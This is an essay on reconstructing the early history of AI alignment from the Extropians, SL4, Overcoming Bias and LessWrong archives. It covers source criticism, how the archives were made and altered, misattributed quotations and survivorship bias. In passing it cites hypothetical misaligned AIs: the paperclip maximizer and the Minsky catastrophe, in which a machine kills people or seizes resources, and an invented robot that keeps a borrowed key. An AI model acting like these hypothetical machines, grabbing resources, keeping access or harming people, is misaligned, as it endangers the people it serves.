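# Reconstructing the early history of AI alignment from online archives

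## The early online communities and the questions historians ask of their records

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act on the values people want them to have. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s, much of the argument about how to achieve alignment, and about what might happen if nobody did, took place on mailing lists, blogs and forums, and a good deal of it is still online.

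Books and wikis now credit particular people with ideas from those years, and readers may reasonably ask what records support these credits. The paperclip maximizer, for example, is an imagined superintelligence (a machine far cleverer than any human) whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which kills everyone because it has a use for their atoms. The edit history of its wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, contains three different credits. At one time the entry credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with describing the idea first, in 2003. An editor changed this to conversations between Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, "circa 2003". A later edit credited the first mention to Yudkowsky alone, on a mailing list. The February 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* credited Bostrom. In January 2026, some veterans of the same mailing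 list met online to debate the future of AI. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), both Yudkowsky and another regular, Anders Sandberg, thought they might have come up with the idea.

### From the Extropians list to the Alignment Forum

Five venues account for most of the surviving discussion.

| Venue | Opened | Form | Started by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians list | 1991 or 1992 | mailing list | Perry Metzger |
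| SL4 | 6 February 2000 | mailing list | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Overcoming Bias | November 2006 | group blog | Robin Hanson |
| LessWrong | February 2009 | group blog and forum | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Alignment Forum | 2018 | forum for researchers | the LessWrong team |

A mailing list is an email address that forwards every message it receives to all subscribers and often stores a copy. Subscribers tend to paste the message they are answering into their reply, so one surviving email can preserve part of another. When Greg A, who ran a small software company, wrote to the SL4 list in March 2000, he left an earlier post by someone called "patrick" below his message, with its date and time.

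The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind, including death. Most were also strongly libertarian. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*, introduced them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who knew some of them, gave a longer and more worried portrait in *The Extropian Creed* (2000). He traces the group back to *Extropy*, a magazine whose first issue, in the late summer of 1988, had a print run of 50 copies. The mailing list grew out of the network formed by the magazine's readers. The list had privacy rules and its record has gaps, but *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* collects about 256,000 messages covering 20 years.

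SL4 was an offshoot of the Extropian community. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for ranking ideas about the future by how much they would startle people. Yudkowsky wanted a place for people already used to the most startling ideas, especially the prospect of superintelligent machines. In a February 2002 notice for an SL4 chat, Yudkowsky warned newcomers that the group preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". Yudkowsky also thanked the Extropians' institute for the use of its chat server, which suggests the split was not hostile. In July 2000 Yudkowsky and others set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

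On a group blog, by contrast, a fixed set of authors publish essays on one site and readers comment underneath. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists Bostrom, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Sandberg among the 21 contributors shown in an early snapshot of Overcoming Bias, along with several people who had little to do with AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long debate there in November and December 2008 about whether a machine could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world.

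LessWrong started with Yudkowsky's posts from that blog and added some features of a forum, letting ordinary members start discussions and vote posts and comments up or down. The Alignment Forum runs on the same software, but only approved members can post there directly.

The venues overlapped and shared members. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists threads that Dai started on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and on LessWrong from 2009. His own list also ran for most of that time. A historian who used only one of these archives would miss years of his posts.

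Seven people come up again and again:

- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, posted on the Extropians list, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014).
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, joined the Extropians list as a teenager and wrote more than anyone else about "Friendly AI", his early name for a superintelligence that benefits people.
- Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was Yudkowsky's most persistent critic among people who took the subject seriously.
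- Wei Dai, a cryptographer, ran everything-list, a mailing list on the idea that all possible worlds exist.
- Max More, a philosopher, co-edited *Extropy* and led the Extropy Institute.
- Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute from 2011 and wrote some of the first histories of the field.
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, came to the subject from academic research.

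### The usual origin story

The usual account begins with Yudkowsky, who had wanted superintelligence built as soon as possible but concluded around the turn of the century that it would be dangerous unless its designers gave it the right goals. He founded SL4 and the Singularity Institute to work on the problem, and reached more readers through Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Bostrom turned the concern into a philosophical argument. He introduced the paperclip maximizer, in 2003, and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His book *Superintelligence* brought both ideas to the general public, and the field then attracted money and researchers.

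People who agree on little else tell this story. On its staff page for *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, MIRI calls its co-founder "a founding researcher of the field of AI alignment". In their academic account of the 2000s, Burden and colleagues focus on Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The philosopher Émile Torres is a fierce opponent who thinks the field's traditional aims would lead to the end of humanity as we know it. Yet in *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) gives Yudkowsky "a pivotal role" and describes Bostrom as a founder of the field's parent discipline, the study of existential risk.

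These accounts probably all started from the same well-known texts, most of them by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if each had reached the same view separately. Even a hostile reading of those texts will have their authors at its centre.

The usual story leaves out other participants. Few people who tell it mention Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who argued with the Singularity Institute on SL4 about whether a machine could work out its own values. Hibbard held that values can only be derived from other values, and he drafted an enforceable regulation for safe AI at the institute's request. He recorded his side of the argument on a web page, *SIAI critique*, where he also accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process.

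### What source criticism asks

Historians use source criticism to decide how far to trust a document. They ask who made it, when, for whom, and how it reached us, and use the answers to decide what it can prove.

A message sent to the Extropians list in October 2000 is a good exercise in reading these records. A subscriber had remarked that Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, was thinking about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky (2000) replied that Minsky's thinking had got no further than a machine that, if asked to solve the Goldbach Conjecture (a very old problem about prime numbers), might wipe people out to stop them interfering.

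Yudkowsky was 21, worked for a new institute with its own theory of the subject, and had just given a talk that Minsky attended without, as far as he could tell, taking anything in. He was writing for people who knew him and might support him. He marked his version of Minsky's words as a paraphrase with the phrase "something along the line of". The message now appears on a web page that a program generated later, in November 2002, from the stored email.

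So the message is good evidence that by October 2000 subscribers to the list had read about a machine that kills people while solving a mathematical problem, with Minsky's name attached. It is also good evidence of what Yudkowsky thought of Minsky, which he wrote it to express. It is weak evidence of Minsky's actual argument. In the message, the machine kills to avoid interference. In the version Wikipedia gave in 2022, the problem is the Riemann hypothesis and the machine takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. The difference in motive matters far more than the difference in problem, because the two motives illustrate different arguments. A historian who wants to credit Minsky with either argument needs a better source than this message.

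Records written at the time can also get simple facts wrong. In April 1999 Yudkowsky announced an earlier mailing list, for people working to bring about the Singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence. The announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, gives the opening date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", but 11 March 1999 was a Thursday. The eleventh of April was a Sunday, so Yudkowsky most likely typed the wrong month. A historian who copied the date without checking it would put the list's opening a month too early.

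Historians also check whether sources that agree are independent. The year the Extropians list began, for example, is uncertain. More (1999), answering a worried subscriber, said that he had nearly all of its messages since it began "in 1991 or 1992". Two years later, More (2001) confirmed that "Perry" had started it and pointed readers to the 1991 entry in the Extropy Institute's own history. Goertzel also gives 1991, but he quotes the Extropians' website in the same essay and may have taken the date from there. If so, the case for 1991 rests only on the institute's account, and More's earlier uncertainty deserves some weight.

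Later editions and memoirs need the same care. The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is now easiest to read as an ebook, which contains "minor updates, corrections, and additional citations". The publisher links each chapter to the original post, and anyone quoting what either man wrote in 2008 should use that post.

A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, covers the period from the Extropians list to LessWrong. It helps fill gaps in the archives, such as the period when much of the discussion had moved from SL4 to live chat. It is decent evidence of what the period felt like to one member, but poor evidence of who was there, because the author names the prominent figures of the early days and admits to being unsure which of them were on the list.

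### Four meanings of "origin"

Originating an idea can mean being the first to use a word for it, the first to state it, the first to argue for it fully, or the one whose statement influenced others. Even a perfect record would not settle who originated an idea until historians said which of these they meant.

In an invented case, four different people mention an idea, coin the word later used for it, argue for it and make it widely known. In 1995 Ruth remarks in one line of an email that a robot with a borrowed key would have a reason to keep it after finishing its errand. Nobody answers. In 1999 Pavel jokes about "key-keeping" on the same list, but he is talking about his flatmates. In 2004 Ingrid, who has never seen the list, publishes a paper on what she calls "retained access". She sets out what goals and knowledge would lead a robot to keep a borrowed key, and she answers the obvious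 objections. In 2009 Tom finds Pavel's joke and Ingrid's paper, and writes a lively blog post that uses Pavel's word for Ingrid's argument. From then on, everyone who worries about key-keeping has read Tom's post.

Pavel was the first to use the word, Ruth was the first to state the idea, and Ingrid was the first to argue for it properly. Other people believe it because of Tom. A wiki editor could credit any of the four with originating the idea and cite a real document.

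Each answer calls for its own kind of search. Typing "key-keeping" into an archive will turn up Pavel but miss Ruth and Ingrid. Finding Ruth requires reading old messages with the idea in mind, and choosing Ingrid over Ruth requires deciding how much of an argument counts as a full one. Tom's claim depends on what other people read, which is often the hardest thing to discover because reading leaves so little trace. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Wei Dai told subscribers to his own list that many people at the Singularity Institute turned out to have been following it for years; those who had only read it had left no messages in its archive.

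In practice, credits tend to mix these meanings. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, arranged early ideas by the date they were stated, and so put Alan Turing under 1951 for predicting that machines would eventually take control. Such a timeline is a reasonable guide to who stated an idea early, but it was not designed to trace who learned it from whom. Burden and colleagues write that Bostrom proposed "what he terms" the orthogonality thesis. Read strictly, this credits him with the name and leaves open whether anyone had the idea before him, though a hasty reader will think he had it first. The entry *riemann hypothesis catastrophe* on the Alignment Forum's wiki suggests that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, then refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length treatment of how to build a benevolent machine, for the details. The entry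 uses "originates" only for Minsky's first statement of the idea, and not for Yudkowsky's longer discussion.

The changing credit for the paperclip maximizer may be partly a confusion of this kind. Each edit changed the verb as well as the name, from "described" to "discussed" and then to "mentioned". The editors could all have been right if Yudkowsky mentioned the idea on a mailing list and discussed it with Bostrom, who was then the first to describe it in a paper.

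## How the archives were made, copied and altered

A record's chain of custody is the sequence of people and machines that kept, copied, converted or altered it. An email sent to the Extropians list in 1999 went through a mail server and was converted into web pages at least twice, and several people then copied those pages to their own sites. A historian of cryptography who works with such material complains in Keyed In's *the chaos archive of old mailing lists* (2024) that it often has no definitive origin or fixed location, and adds that a mailing-list archive can disappear whenever its host decides to stop keeping it.

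### The private years of the Extropians list

For roughly its first five years the Extropians list was private, and subscribers needed an author's permission to forward a message. In August 1996, just after the list opened, a subscriber named Eugene Leitl asked whether the old messages were on the web. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, replied that they probably never would be, because anyone who published them would have to get permission from "a ton of people" or take the blame for not asking. Freeman concluded that anything of value on the old list was "essentially lost".

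Quoting complicated the permissions, because releasing one person's message often meant releasing part of someone else's. Max More suggested that old subscribers add their best posts to the new archive themselves, provided that everyone they quoted had agreed, but he admitted that most people might find this too much trouble.

The reason for the rule is less clear. Freeman guessed that somebody had once tried to sell the archives on AMIX, an early online market for information, but More did not remember that. He wrote that the list had always been private, partly so that people could speak without their views getting back to their employers. His account deserves more weight than Freeman's guess because he had helped make the policy, though he also asked others involved to add what they remembered.

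More gave two different answers about whether the early messages survived. In August 1996 he told Leitl that there was "no archive for the first five years of the list". In June 1999 it emerged that Yudkowsky, by then a regular on the list, had mistaken the start of the public archive in 1996 for the start of the list. Another subscriber, Harvey Newstrom, corrected him and added that the early days "were not archived". Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. That evening More told him to relax, because More himself had "practically all of it" and believed that at least a couple of other people did too.

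The two answers are compatible if More meant different things by "archive". Leitl had asked about a web-based one, and More may not have counted the old mail on his own computer. On that reading, at least one private collection still held the early messages intact in 1999, and by "lost" Freeman meant inaccessible. No public source shows whether the collection still exists. Hal Finney, a cryptographer and long-standing subscriber, wrote in 2006 that much of the early discussion had been lost and that it might never be possible to restore it. Giulio Prisco quotes the remark in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*. Finney either had not heard of More's copy or did not expect it to be published.

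A few parts of the private list survive because someone forwarded them. In June 1994 the list's administrators sent subscribers a page of statistics, which Wilson (1994) forwarded to the Cypherpunks, a cryptography mailing list, as *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*. The Cypherpunks messages are still on a server at MIT. The page lists totals of 24 messages and 21 senders, and gives the addresses of the most frequent posters. The figures need checking, because the heading covers the twelve days from 23 May to 3 June but the daily averages match the total only if it is divided by seven.

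### The public archive and its copies

The public record starts in the last week of July 1996. On 25 July, More told subscribers in *The Extropian Principles* (1996) that the list had moved to a new server, run by David McFadzean, and that posts were now appearing in its archive.

Muehlhauser got the date wrong when he wrote, in his 2012 timeline of early ideas about AI risk, that discussions from before 1998 were private by agreement among subscribers. He uploaded the posts he could find from 1998 onwards, but Wei Dai noticed that the files also contained messages from 1996 and 1997, and asked in the comments why those were supposed to be private. Muehlhauser replied, "I probably got the year wrong." Anyone who read the timeline without the comments would have thought that more than seventeen months of public messages were private.

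Even after 1996, the public archive may not hold everything the group wrote. In May 1998, More announced in *META* (More, 1998) that the list would split in two. The open list would keep the old address, and paid-up members of the institute would use a second list to discuss ideas in depth without going over the basics. He did not say whether anyone would archive the members' list. If that list ran as planned, the public archive may be missing some of the more careful discussion of those years.

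In April 2002, McFadzean opened a web bulletin board and loaded it with every message sent to the list since July 1996 (*ANNOUNCE*, 2002). The software created an account for everyone who had ever posted to the list. It also copied new posts between the board and the list, so some of the later "emails" in the archive were first posted on the website.

For years the main public copy was hard to search. The site that hosted it used a robots.txt file to request that search engines skip its pages, so Google showed none of the posts. Dai discovered this in 2012 and put a mirror (a duplicate on another server) on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that search engines could index it. Before then, searching Google for the exact words of an Extropians message returned nothing from that archive, so claims from that period that a phrase had no earlier use are worth checking again.

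The old list stopped in 2003, and its successor, extropy-chat, is still running. A commenter on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, evidently Adrian Tymes, who had posted on both lists, recalled that the old one "ran into technical hiccups" before people set it up again on a new platform. The gap between Dai's mirror of the old list and the new list's archive appears to be less than seven months, not "about a year and a half" as claimed in the comments. The mirror includes *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*, a conference programme that Hughes (2003) sent to the old list on 11 April 2003, and the page links to a later message. According to Turing Church, the new list's official archive starts in October 2003.

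The gap therefore begins no earlier than 11 April 2003 and ends that October. It is less than seven months long and could be much shorter, since the April message was not the last. An eighteen-month gap would put the end of the old list in about April 2002, so the commenter may have misread the year.

| Copy | Kept by | Messages covered |
|---|---|---|
| Private collections | Max More and perhaps others | 1991 or 1992 to at least June 1999 |
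| First public archive | David McFadzean | from July 1996 |
| Mirror on GitHub | Wei Dai | 1996 to 2003 |
| Archive of extropy-chat | the new list's server | from October 2003 |

Another set of web pages in circulation dates from November 2002 and January 2003, when a program regenerated the pages from the stored mail. These pages cannot include the old list's last months, so anyone who used only them would overestimate the length of the gap.

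The institute behind the list no longer exists. In May 2006, *ANNOUNCE* (Vita-More, 2006) told members that the board regarded the institute's mission as "essentially completed" and had voted to close it. By 2017, when Deku-shrub was collecting back issues of the group's magazine (*Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives*, 2017), the institute's website was slow and broken. Volunteers now do most of the preserving. The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* states that no complete archive of the list exists. That is true of the public copies, but More's message of June 1999 gives reason to doubt that it is true of private ones.

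### The shorter history of SL4

Fewer people have maintained the SL4 archive. The list never had a long private period like that of the Extropians, and messages survive from its first weeks in early 2000. Dai, a former participant, hosts widely used copies of both lists' archives. The running numbers in the web addresses of SL4 messages go past ten thousand, which gives a rough idea of the list's size but not an exact count, because the numbers track files, and a file may contain things other than genuine messages.

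The mail archive also omits members' live chats, unless somebody saved a log and posted it. Yudkowsky (2002) told the Extropians in *CHAT* that SL4's monthly chats had been going well and invited them to one of their own on "Sunday, May 9th". He sent the message on 9 May 2002, a Thursday, so any log of that chat could be from that day or the following Sunday, 12 May.

### What a stored message contains

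An email has two parts. The header is a block of labelled lines, most of which readers never see, and the body is the text. For a historian, these are the parts that matter most:

- The sender line gives a name and an address. People changed addresses when they changed jobs, so one person may appear under several.
- The date normally comes from the clock on the sender's own computer.
- The message identifier is a long string of characters, intended to be unique, which lets a program recognise the same message in two archives.
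- The reply reference repeats the identifier of the message being answered. Some mail programs of the 1990s left it out, and archive software then has to guess from the subject line.
- The body often includes passages from earlier messages, usually with a ">" at the start of each line.

Most of the Extropians pages come from hypermail, a program that turns stored mail into web pages. It keeps the text of each message but changes some of the information around it. More's reply to Yudkowsky survives in two web versions. The older one gives the time as 20:48:52, with a code showing that the sender's clock was seven hours behind Greenwich. The version generated in 2002 gives the same moment as 21:48:52 Mountain time.

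An hour's difference between clocks can change a message's date. Later that evening, More (1999), in *META*, suggested closing the list while the institute reconsidered its purpose. The converted page dates his message 17 June at 00:14. If More's clock had not changed since his reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote it at 23:14 on 16 June. Historians should put both times on the same clock before deciding which of two people posted an idea first.

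A sender's clock can also be badly wrong. One index page, titled *Extropians*, lists 1,633 messages, the first dated 25 July 1996 and the last 7 February 2036. The subject lines are about the Concorde crash, the sinking of the submarine *Kursk* and the 2000 Democratic convention, so the messages date from the summer of 2000. The 2036 date is false, and the 1996 date probably is too. More did announce the public archive on 25 July 1996, but this message's date is poor evidence that the archive began then.

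Conversion can also put header lines in the body of a message. The page for Hughes's conference programme shows a long message identifier, the list's return address and the words "Precedence: bulk" above the first line he wrote. The identifier may have run onto a second line, causing the conversion program to treat the header as finished. A word count of the message would include these stray lines.

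Other software also altered the text. McFadzean's bulletin board added a backslash before each apostrophe in his announcement, so it reads "I\'ve customized the BBS software". The extropy-chat archive replaces the @ sign in addresses with "at" to hinder spammers, and replaces the formatted version of Vita-More's letter with a note that an attachment "was scrubbed". Programs that extract plain text from web pages sometimes drop anything that was a link. In a text-only copy of More's proposal of June 1999, the crucial sentence begins "Shut down <>", with the name of the list missing.

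Ideally, everyone who handled an archive would record what they changed. The rescue of the mailing list for Nupedia, the encyclopedia project that came before Wikipedia, is a fairly good model. *Nupedia-l Archives* gives the exact command its maker used to download the messages from an Internet Archive copy of August 2003, but the maker only "believes" that the files were processed further and does not list the changes.

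### How quoted words end up under the wrong name

More's reply of 16 June 1999 is easy to misread. His name is at the top of the page and his signature is at the bottom, but he wrote only 32 of the roughly 140 words between them. The rest is Yudkowsky's outburst about the Library of Alexandria, which More pasted in above his answer. More's mail program introduced it with "At 05:57 AM 6/16/99 -0500, you wrote", which does not name Yudkowsky. Someone who found the page by searching for "Alexandria" could easily report that Max More accused his own institute of throwing humanity's heritage in the trash.

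Readers can avoid the mistake using the message alone, because the ">" marks show that the passage is a quotation and More's first words are "Eliezer, relax!" To be certain, they can look for a message sent at 05:57 on 16 June by a clock five hours behind Greenwich. Yudkowsky's message has that time in its header, and the text matches. The same check works for any quotation whose original survives. Where the original is lost, as with most of the private list, the quotation may be the only surviving copy, and its wording depends on how carefully the person who quoted it cut it.

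Replies inserted in the middle of a quoted sentence are harder to follow. In December 2004 Justin Corwin, who was trying to build an AI company, sent SL4 an essay on how to explain the value of AI to investors. Yudkowsky answered it a few lines at a time. Corwin had written that he wanted to express what AI was "likely to actually do for us, in a conservative, defensible sense". Yudkowsky inserted "Turn the solar system into paperclips" after "do" and left the rest of Corwin's sentence below it. The joke is obvious when the ">" marks are in place, but if a copy loses them, the two men's words run together into one garbled sentence under Yudkowsky's name. His message also quotes much of the essay, so a search by sender will attribute to him Corwin's view that AI will advance through a series of plateaus, which Yudkowsky was attacking.

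Software that separates quoted from new text by looking for ">" makes smaller errors. An Extropians reply of October 2001 quotes a long message in which More objects to other people using the name "exi" for their lists. A mail program broke one of More's lines in two, leaving the word "for" on its own line without a ">", so the software would attribute it to the person replying. One misattributed word is harmless, but when a long quotation is broken this way, several lines of an argument can be attributed to someone who never made it.

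### Edits and deletions on blogs and forums

Once an email had gone out to a mailing list, its author could no longer change it, because every subscriber had a copy. Blog and forum posts can usually be edited by their author later, so posts on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong are weaker evidence than emails of what someone thought on the date shown.

Some writers mark their changes. In the discussion under Muehlhauser's timeline, somebody asked when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would be published. The line directly below the question begins "UPDATE 2014-01-07" and gives the publisher's estimate of July 2014. After it comes a forecast with a range starting in October 2013. Without the label, a reader would probably think the update was the older of the two. In the thread about the Extropy magazines, Phil Goetz offered to supply scans of missing issues and later reworded the offer to make his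 email address clearer. He said so in another comment, but the page no longer has the original wording. LessWrong puts an asterisk beside the date of an edited comment, which shows that the comment changed but not how.

Internet Archive snapshots can help date an edit. If one snapshot has the old wording and the next has the new, the edit happened between those two dates. The Alignment Forum's wiki keeps its edit history, so anyone can see that it changed whom it credits with the paperclip maximizer. But MIRI replaced one of its papers with a revised version, and readers need an outside copy of the original to see the difference.

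LessWrong's founders imported Yudkowsky's posts and the readers' comments from Overcoming Bias in 2009, and a new team moved the whole site to new software around 2018. Hanson's posts stayed on Overcoming Bias, which has also changed hosts. As a result, the two sides of an argument from 2008 are now on different sites, and a link from one to the other may lead to a later copy.

A high score on one of these older posts is evidence of its later reputation, not of what readers thought when it was published. Overcoming Bias had no voting when Yudkowsky wrote there, so all the votes on his 2007 and 2008 posts were cast later by members of LessWrong, some of them many years later, when he was already famous. LessWrong's present software also gives more weight to established members' votes.

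Commenters' names can also be lost. When members close their accounts, their comments may stay up without the name, so replies address someone who is no longer identified. Copying can remove names too, and some text copies of the discussion with Muehlhauser omit all of them. It is still clear that he wrote "I probably got the year wrong", because the comment answers a question about something he had said, but most comments contain no such clue to who wrote them.

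The best-known removal was in July 2010, when Yudkowsky deleted a LessWrong post by a member called Roko and banned discussion of its idea on the site for several years. The post argued that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help bring it about. Outsiders had saved copies, and the ban made people curious, so the post is now far better known than most that stayed up. Readers now get its text largely from people who wanted to criticise LessWrong. These copies may be accurate, but their source is a reason to compare them and to check whether they include the comments posted before the deletion.

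### The Extropians explorer

The easiest way to read the Extropians list today is a searchable website, which its maker describes in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. The maker "vibecoded" the site with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which wrote much of the software from instructions in ordinary English. The first version had about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. After Tymes mentioned extropy-chat, the maker added that archive, and the total rose to 256,000. Nearly half the collection therefore dates from October 2003 or later, so anyone counting messages about AI in the 1990s should separate the two lists first.

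The explorer makes it practical to follow a discussion from start to finish or see everything one author sent, which was tedious on the older pages. Dead links have a button that looks for a saved copy in the Internet Archive, and a glossary explains the list's jargon, such as "GMI" for a guaranteed minimal income. The maker also computed an embedding for each message, a list of numbers representing what the text is about, and used the embeddings to draw a map that places messages about similar things close together. Groups of neighbouring messages have labels, so a historian looking for early worries about machine goals can browse a whole group without knowing what words people used for those worries.

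However, visitors cannot type in an idea and get back the messages closest to it in meaning, because the site runs on a small server. The topic tags depend on keywords, so a message that discusses AI in unexpected terms may not have the AI tag. Like every public copy, the explorer lacks messages from the private years before July 1996. Its maker has not promised to keep it up to date, and says the enlarged collection spans "over 20 years". The two lists together have run for closer to thirty, so either the phrase is imprecise or some of the later messages are missing.

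The explorer also "tidied up" the way messages display quotations. This makes long threads much more pleasant to read, but a program now determines where one person's words stop and another's begin. It is worth checking a message in Dai's mirror, which keeps the ">" marks, before quoting it from the explorer.

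## What was lost and how the loss distorts the picture

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from surviving records as if they were complete. In the early history of AI alignment, it mostly favours people who later became well known, because their messages are the easiest to find. If three people had the same idea in 1995 and only one posted it to a mailing list with a searchable archive, that person will probably get the credit.

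### From a thought to a search result

Someone who worried about intelligent machines in 1994 had to get past several filters to be visible to a historian now. They had to be online, which then mostly meant having an account through a university or a technology company. They also had to post, and many subscribers only read, like the Singularity Institute people who followed Wei Dai's list for years without writing to it. A machine had to store the message, which happened with SL4's live chats only if a member saved the log. Somebody had to copy the archive before its host shut down, a search engine had to index the copy, and somebody later had to think the material worth collecting.

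Moderate losses at each stage compound into a large one. Suppose, using invented figures, that half the people who had a certain idea were online and a fifth of those posted it. If machines stored nine-tenths of the posts, people copied two-thirds of those, and search engines indexed half of the copies, a search today would find posts by 3% of the people who had the idea.

The first two filters are the hardest to correct for, because a thought nobody posted leaves no gap in an archive. Statistical methods can at best estimate how many sent messages the archives lost.

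Nobody seems to have measured all these filters for the early AI lists, but paper letters are a good parallel. In *A Critical Collection History of Nineteenth-century Women's Letters*, Pikkanen, La Mela and colleagues (2025) combined the catalogues of Finland's main archives into one dataset of about 1.2 million letters and 114,000 people. At the two institutions they examined most closely, only about 2% of the people had a collection in their own name. About 80% of people with a collection also appear in outside reference works and databases, compared with 19% of everyone in the dataset. The people in that 19% account for 85% of the letters.

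The Finnish team could also compare the archives with the post office's totals. The archives hold a small share of the letters Finns sent, and that share fell further after the mid-1880s, when many more people were learning to write. Anyone who judged the growth of letter-writing from the archives alone would miss most of it.

Less famous people do survive in such collections, usually because they were close to someone with an archive. Aline Reuter left 8,178 letters, more than any other woman in the dataset, but has no Wikipedia page and no collection in her own name. The little that historians have written about her is mostly in entries on her family, including three sons who became professors. Similarly, many Extropians' posts are easy to read today because they happened to be arguing with Nick Bostrom or Eliezer Yudkowsky.

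### Why lists with famous members survive

Books and government records have institutions whose job is to keep them. *Scarcity or Abundance?*, an essay from the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, points out that nobody has a clear duty to keep free web material, which is closer to postcards and comic books. Enthusiasts have usually saved those.

The essay also explains why neglect harms digital records more than paper. Ink fades slowly, so a box of letters forgotten in an attic may still be readable fifty years later. Archivists call this "preservation through neglect". A digital file tends to fail all at once, so someone has to choose to preserve it while it still exists.

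People are more likely to want a record if it features someone they have heard of. The essay's example is *Bert Is Evil*, a joke website that showed the *Sesame Street* puppet with villains. Its maker deleted it in October 2001 and asked fans to stop spreading it. But the site had been a cult favourite for years, so other people had already copied it, and several copies stayed up. An equally good joke site without fans would probably have been lost.

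Luke Muehlhauser gathered the posts from the Extropians list in 2012 because he was writing about the history of AI risk, and Dai made his mirror after reading Muehlhauser's post. By then Bostrom had an institute at Oxford and Yudkowsky had a large readership. Their reputations helped save the list, which historians now use to explain how the two men became influential.

An invented example shows how much uneven survival can mislead. Ten mailing lists each discuss an idea five times in the same year. One list has members who later become famous, and 90% of its messages survive, compared with 10% for each of the others. On average, 4.5 mentions survive from that list and 4.5 from the other nine combined, so it accounts for half the surviving discussion although it produced only a tenth of the original. If each list was equally likely to mention the idea first, this one will appear to have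 been first about half the time, instead of one time in ten.

The Extropians list may have been unusually important, and people may have saved it for that reason, but the number of surviving messages cannot show whether this is true. A fairer comparison would use archives that people kept for reasons unrelated to AI, such as those of the Cypherpunks or of Usenet, an older network of public discussion groups. If the same ideas appear there just as early, from people with no connection to the Extropians, then the ideas were probably in wider circulation and did not originate with the Extropians.

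### How late is the first surviving mention?

The first surviving mention of an idea is the earliest known record of it, and it may be later than the first use. With two simplifying assumptions, the average delay is easy to calculate. People repeat the idea at a steady average rate, r, and each mention survives with the same chance, p, regardless of what happens to the others. The first surviving mention then trails the first use by an average of

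(1 − p) / (rp).

If people mention the idea once every two months and a quarter of mentions survive, three mentions are lost on average before one survives. The earliest surviving mention therefore dates, on average, from six months after the first mention.

The delay varies widely around this average. In this example, there is a one-in-four chance that the first mention survives and there is no delay, and about a one-in-ten chance that the delay is longer than sixteen months. Rarer ideas have much longer delays, averaging three years at the same survival rate if people mention the idea only once a year.

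Historians seldom know r or p, but they can observe the product rp, which is the rate at which surviving mentions appear. The expected delay is never longer than the average gap between surviving mentions. So if the early surviving mentions of an idea are about eight months apart, as in the example, a historian can allow an average of up to eight months between the first mention and the earliest surviving one. This allowance will be too short if the idea caught on slowly, because people mentioned it less often at first than they did later.

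A few months' delay matters little when one person has a clear lead. It matters a great deal when two people are close together and their records had different chances of surviving. Suppose A describes an idea in one email, which has a 0.2 chance of surviving. B describes it a year later in a published paper, which has a 0.95 chance. B wrongly gets the credit whenever A's email is lost and B's paper survives:

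0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

So B gets the credit 76% of the time, A gets it 20% of the time, and in the remaining 4% both records are lost. Neither A nor B has been dishonest, and the historian has correctly reported the earliest document available.

Repetition helps A. If A had made the point in three emails, each with a 0.2 chance of surviving, B would get the credit only 49% of the time. But this works only if the three emails survive or disappear independently. If A sent all three to one list and the list's server failed, all three would be lost and the repetition would not have helped.

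### When whole years are missing

This arithmetic doesn't help with the private years of the Extropians list, before July 1996. For those years p is practically zero, so the formula gives an endless delay, but in practice the delay lasts until the archive begins. An idea that subscribers had discussed every week since 1992 could first appear in the surviving record on the same date as one that someone invented in the last week of July 1996.

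A good record of later years does not make up for missing earlier ones. A historian who established that 95% of the messages from 1997 survive would still not know what people said in 1993. It is therefore sensible to write that an idea was in use "by August 1996" rather than that it appeared then, and to be suspicious if many ideas seem to begin in the archive's first few months.

The messages sometimes suggest that an idea is older than the archive. If someone used an unusual term in August 1996 without explaining it, and nobody asked what it meant, subscribers had probably seen it before. But we can't tell from this how much older the idea is or who came up with it.

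### Estimating how many messages are gone

Where an archive is only partly damaged, replies can reveal some of the gaps. A historian can list every message whose identifier appears in a surviving reply and check how many of them the archive holds. If the replies cite 1,500 different messages and 75 of them are missing, about 5% of the messages that received replies have been lost. A lost message's identifier often includes a date and the name of the sender's machine, and the reply may quote part of the text.

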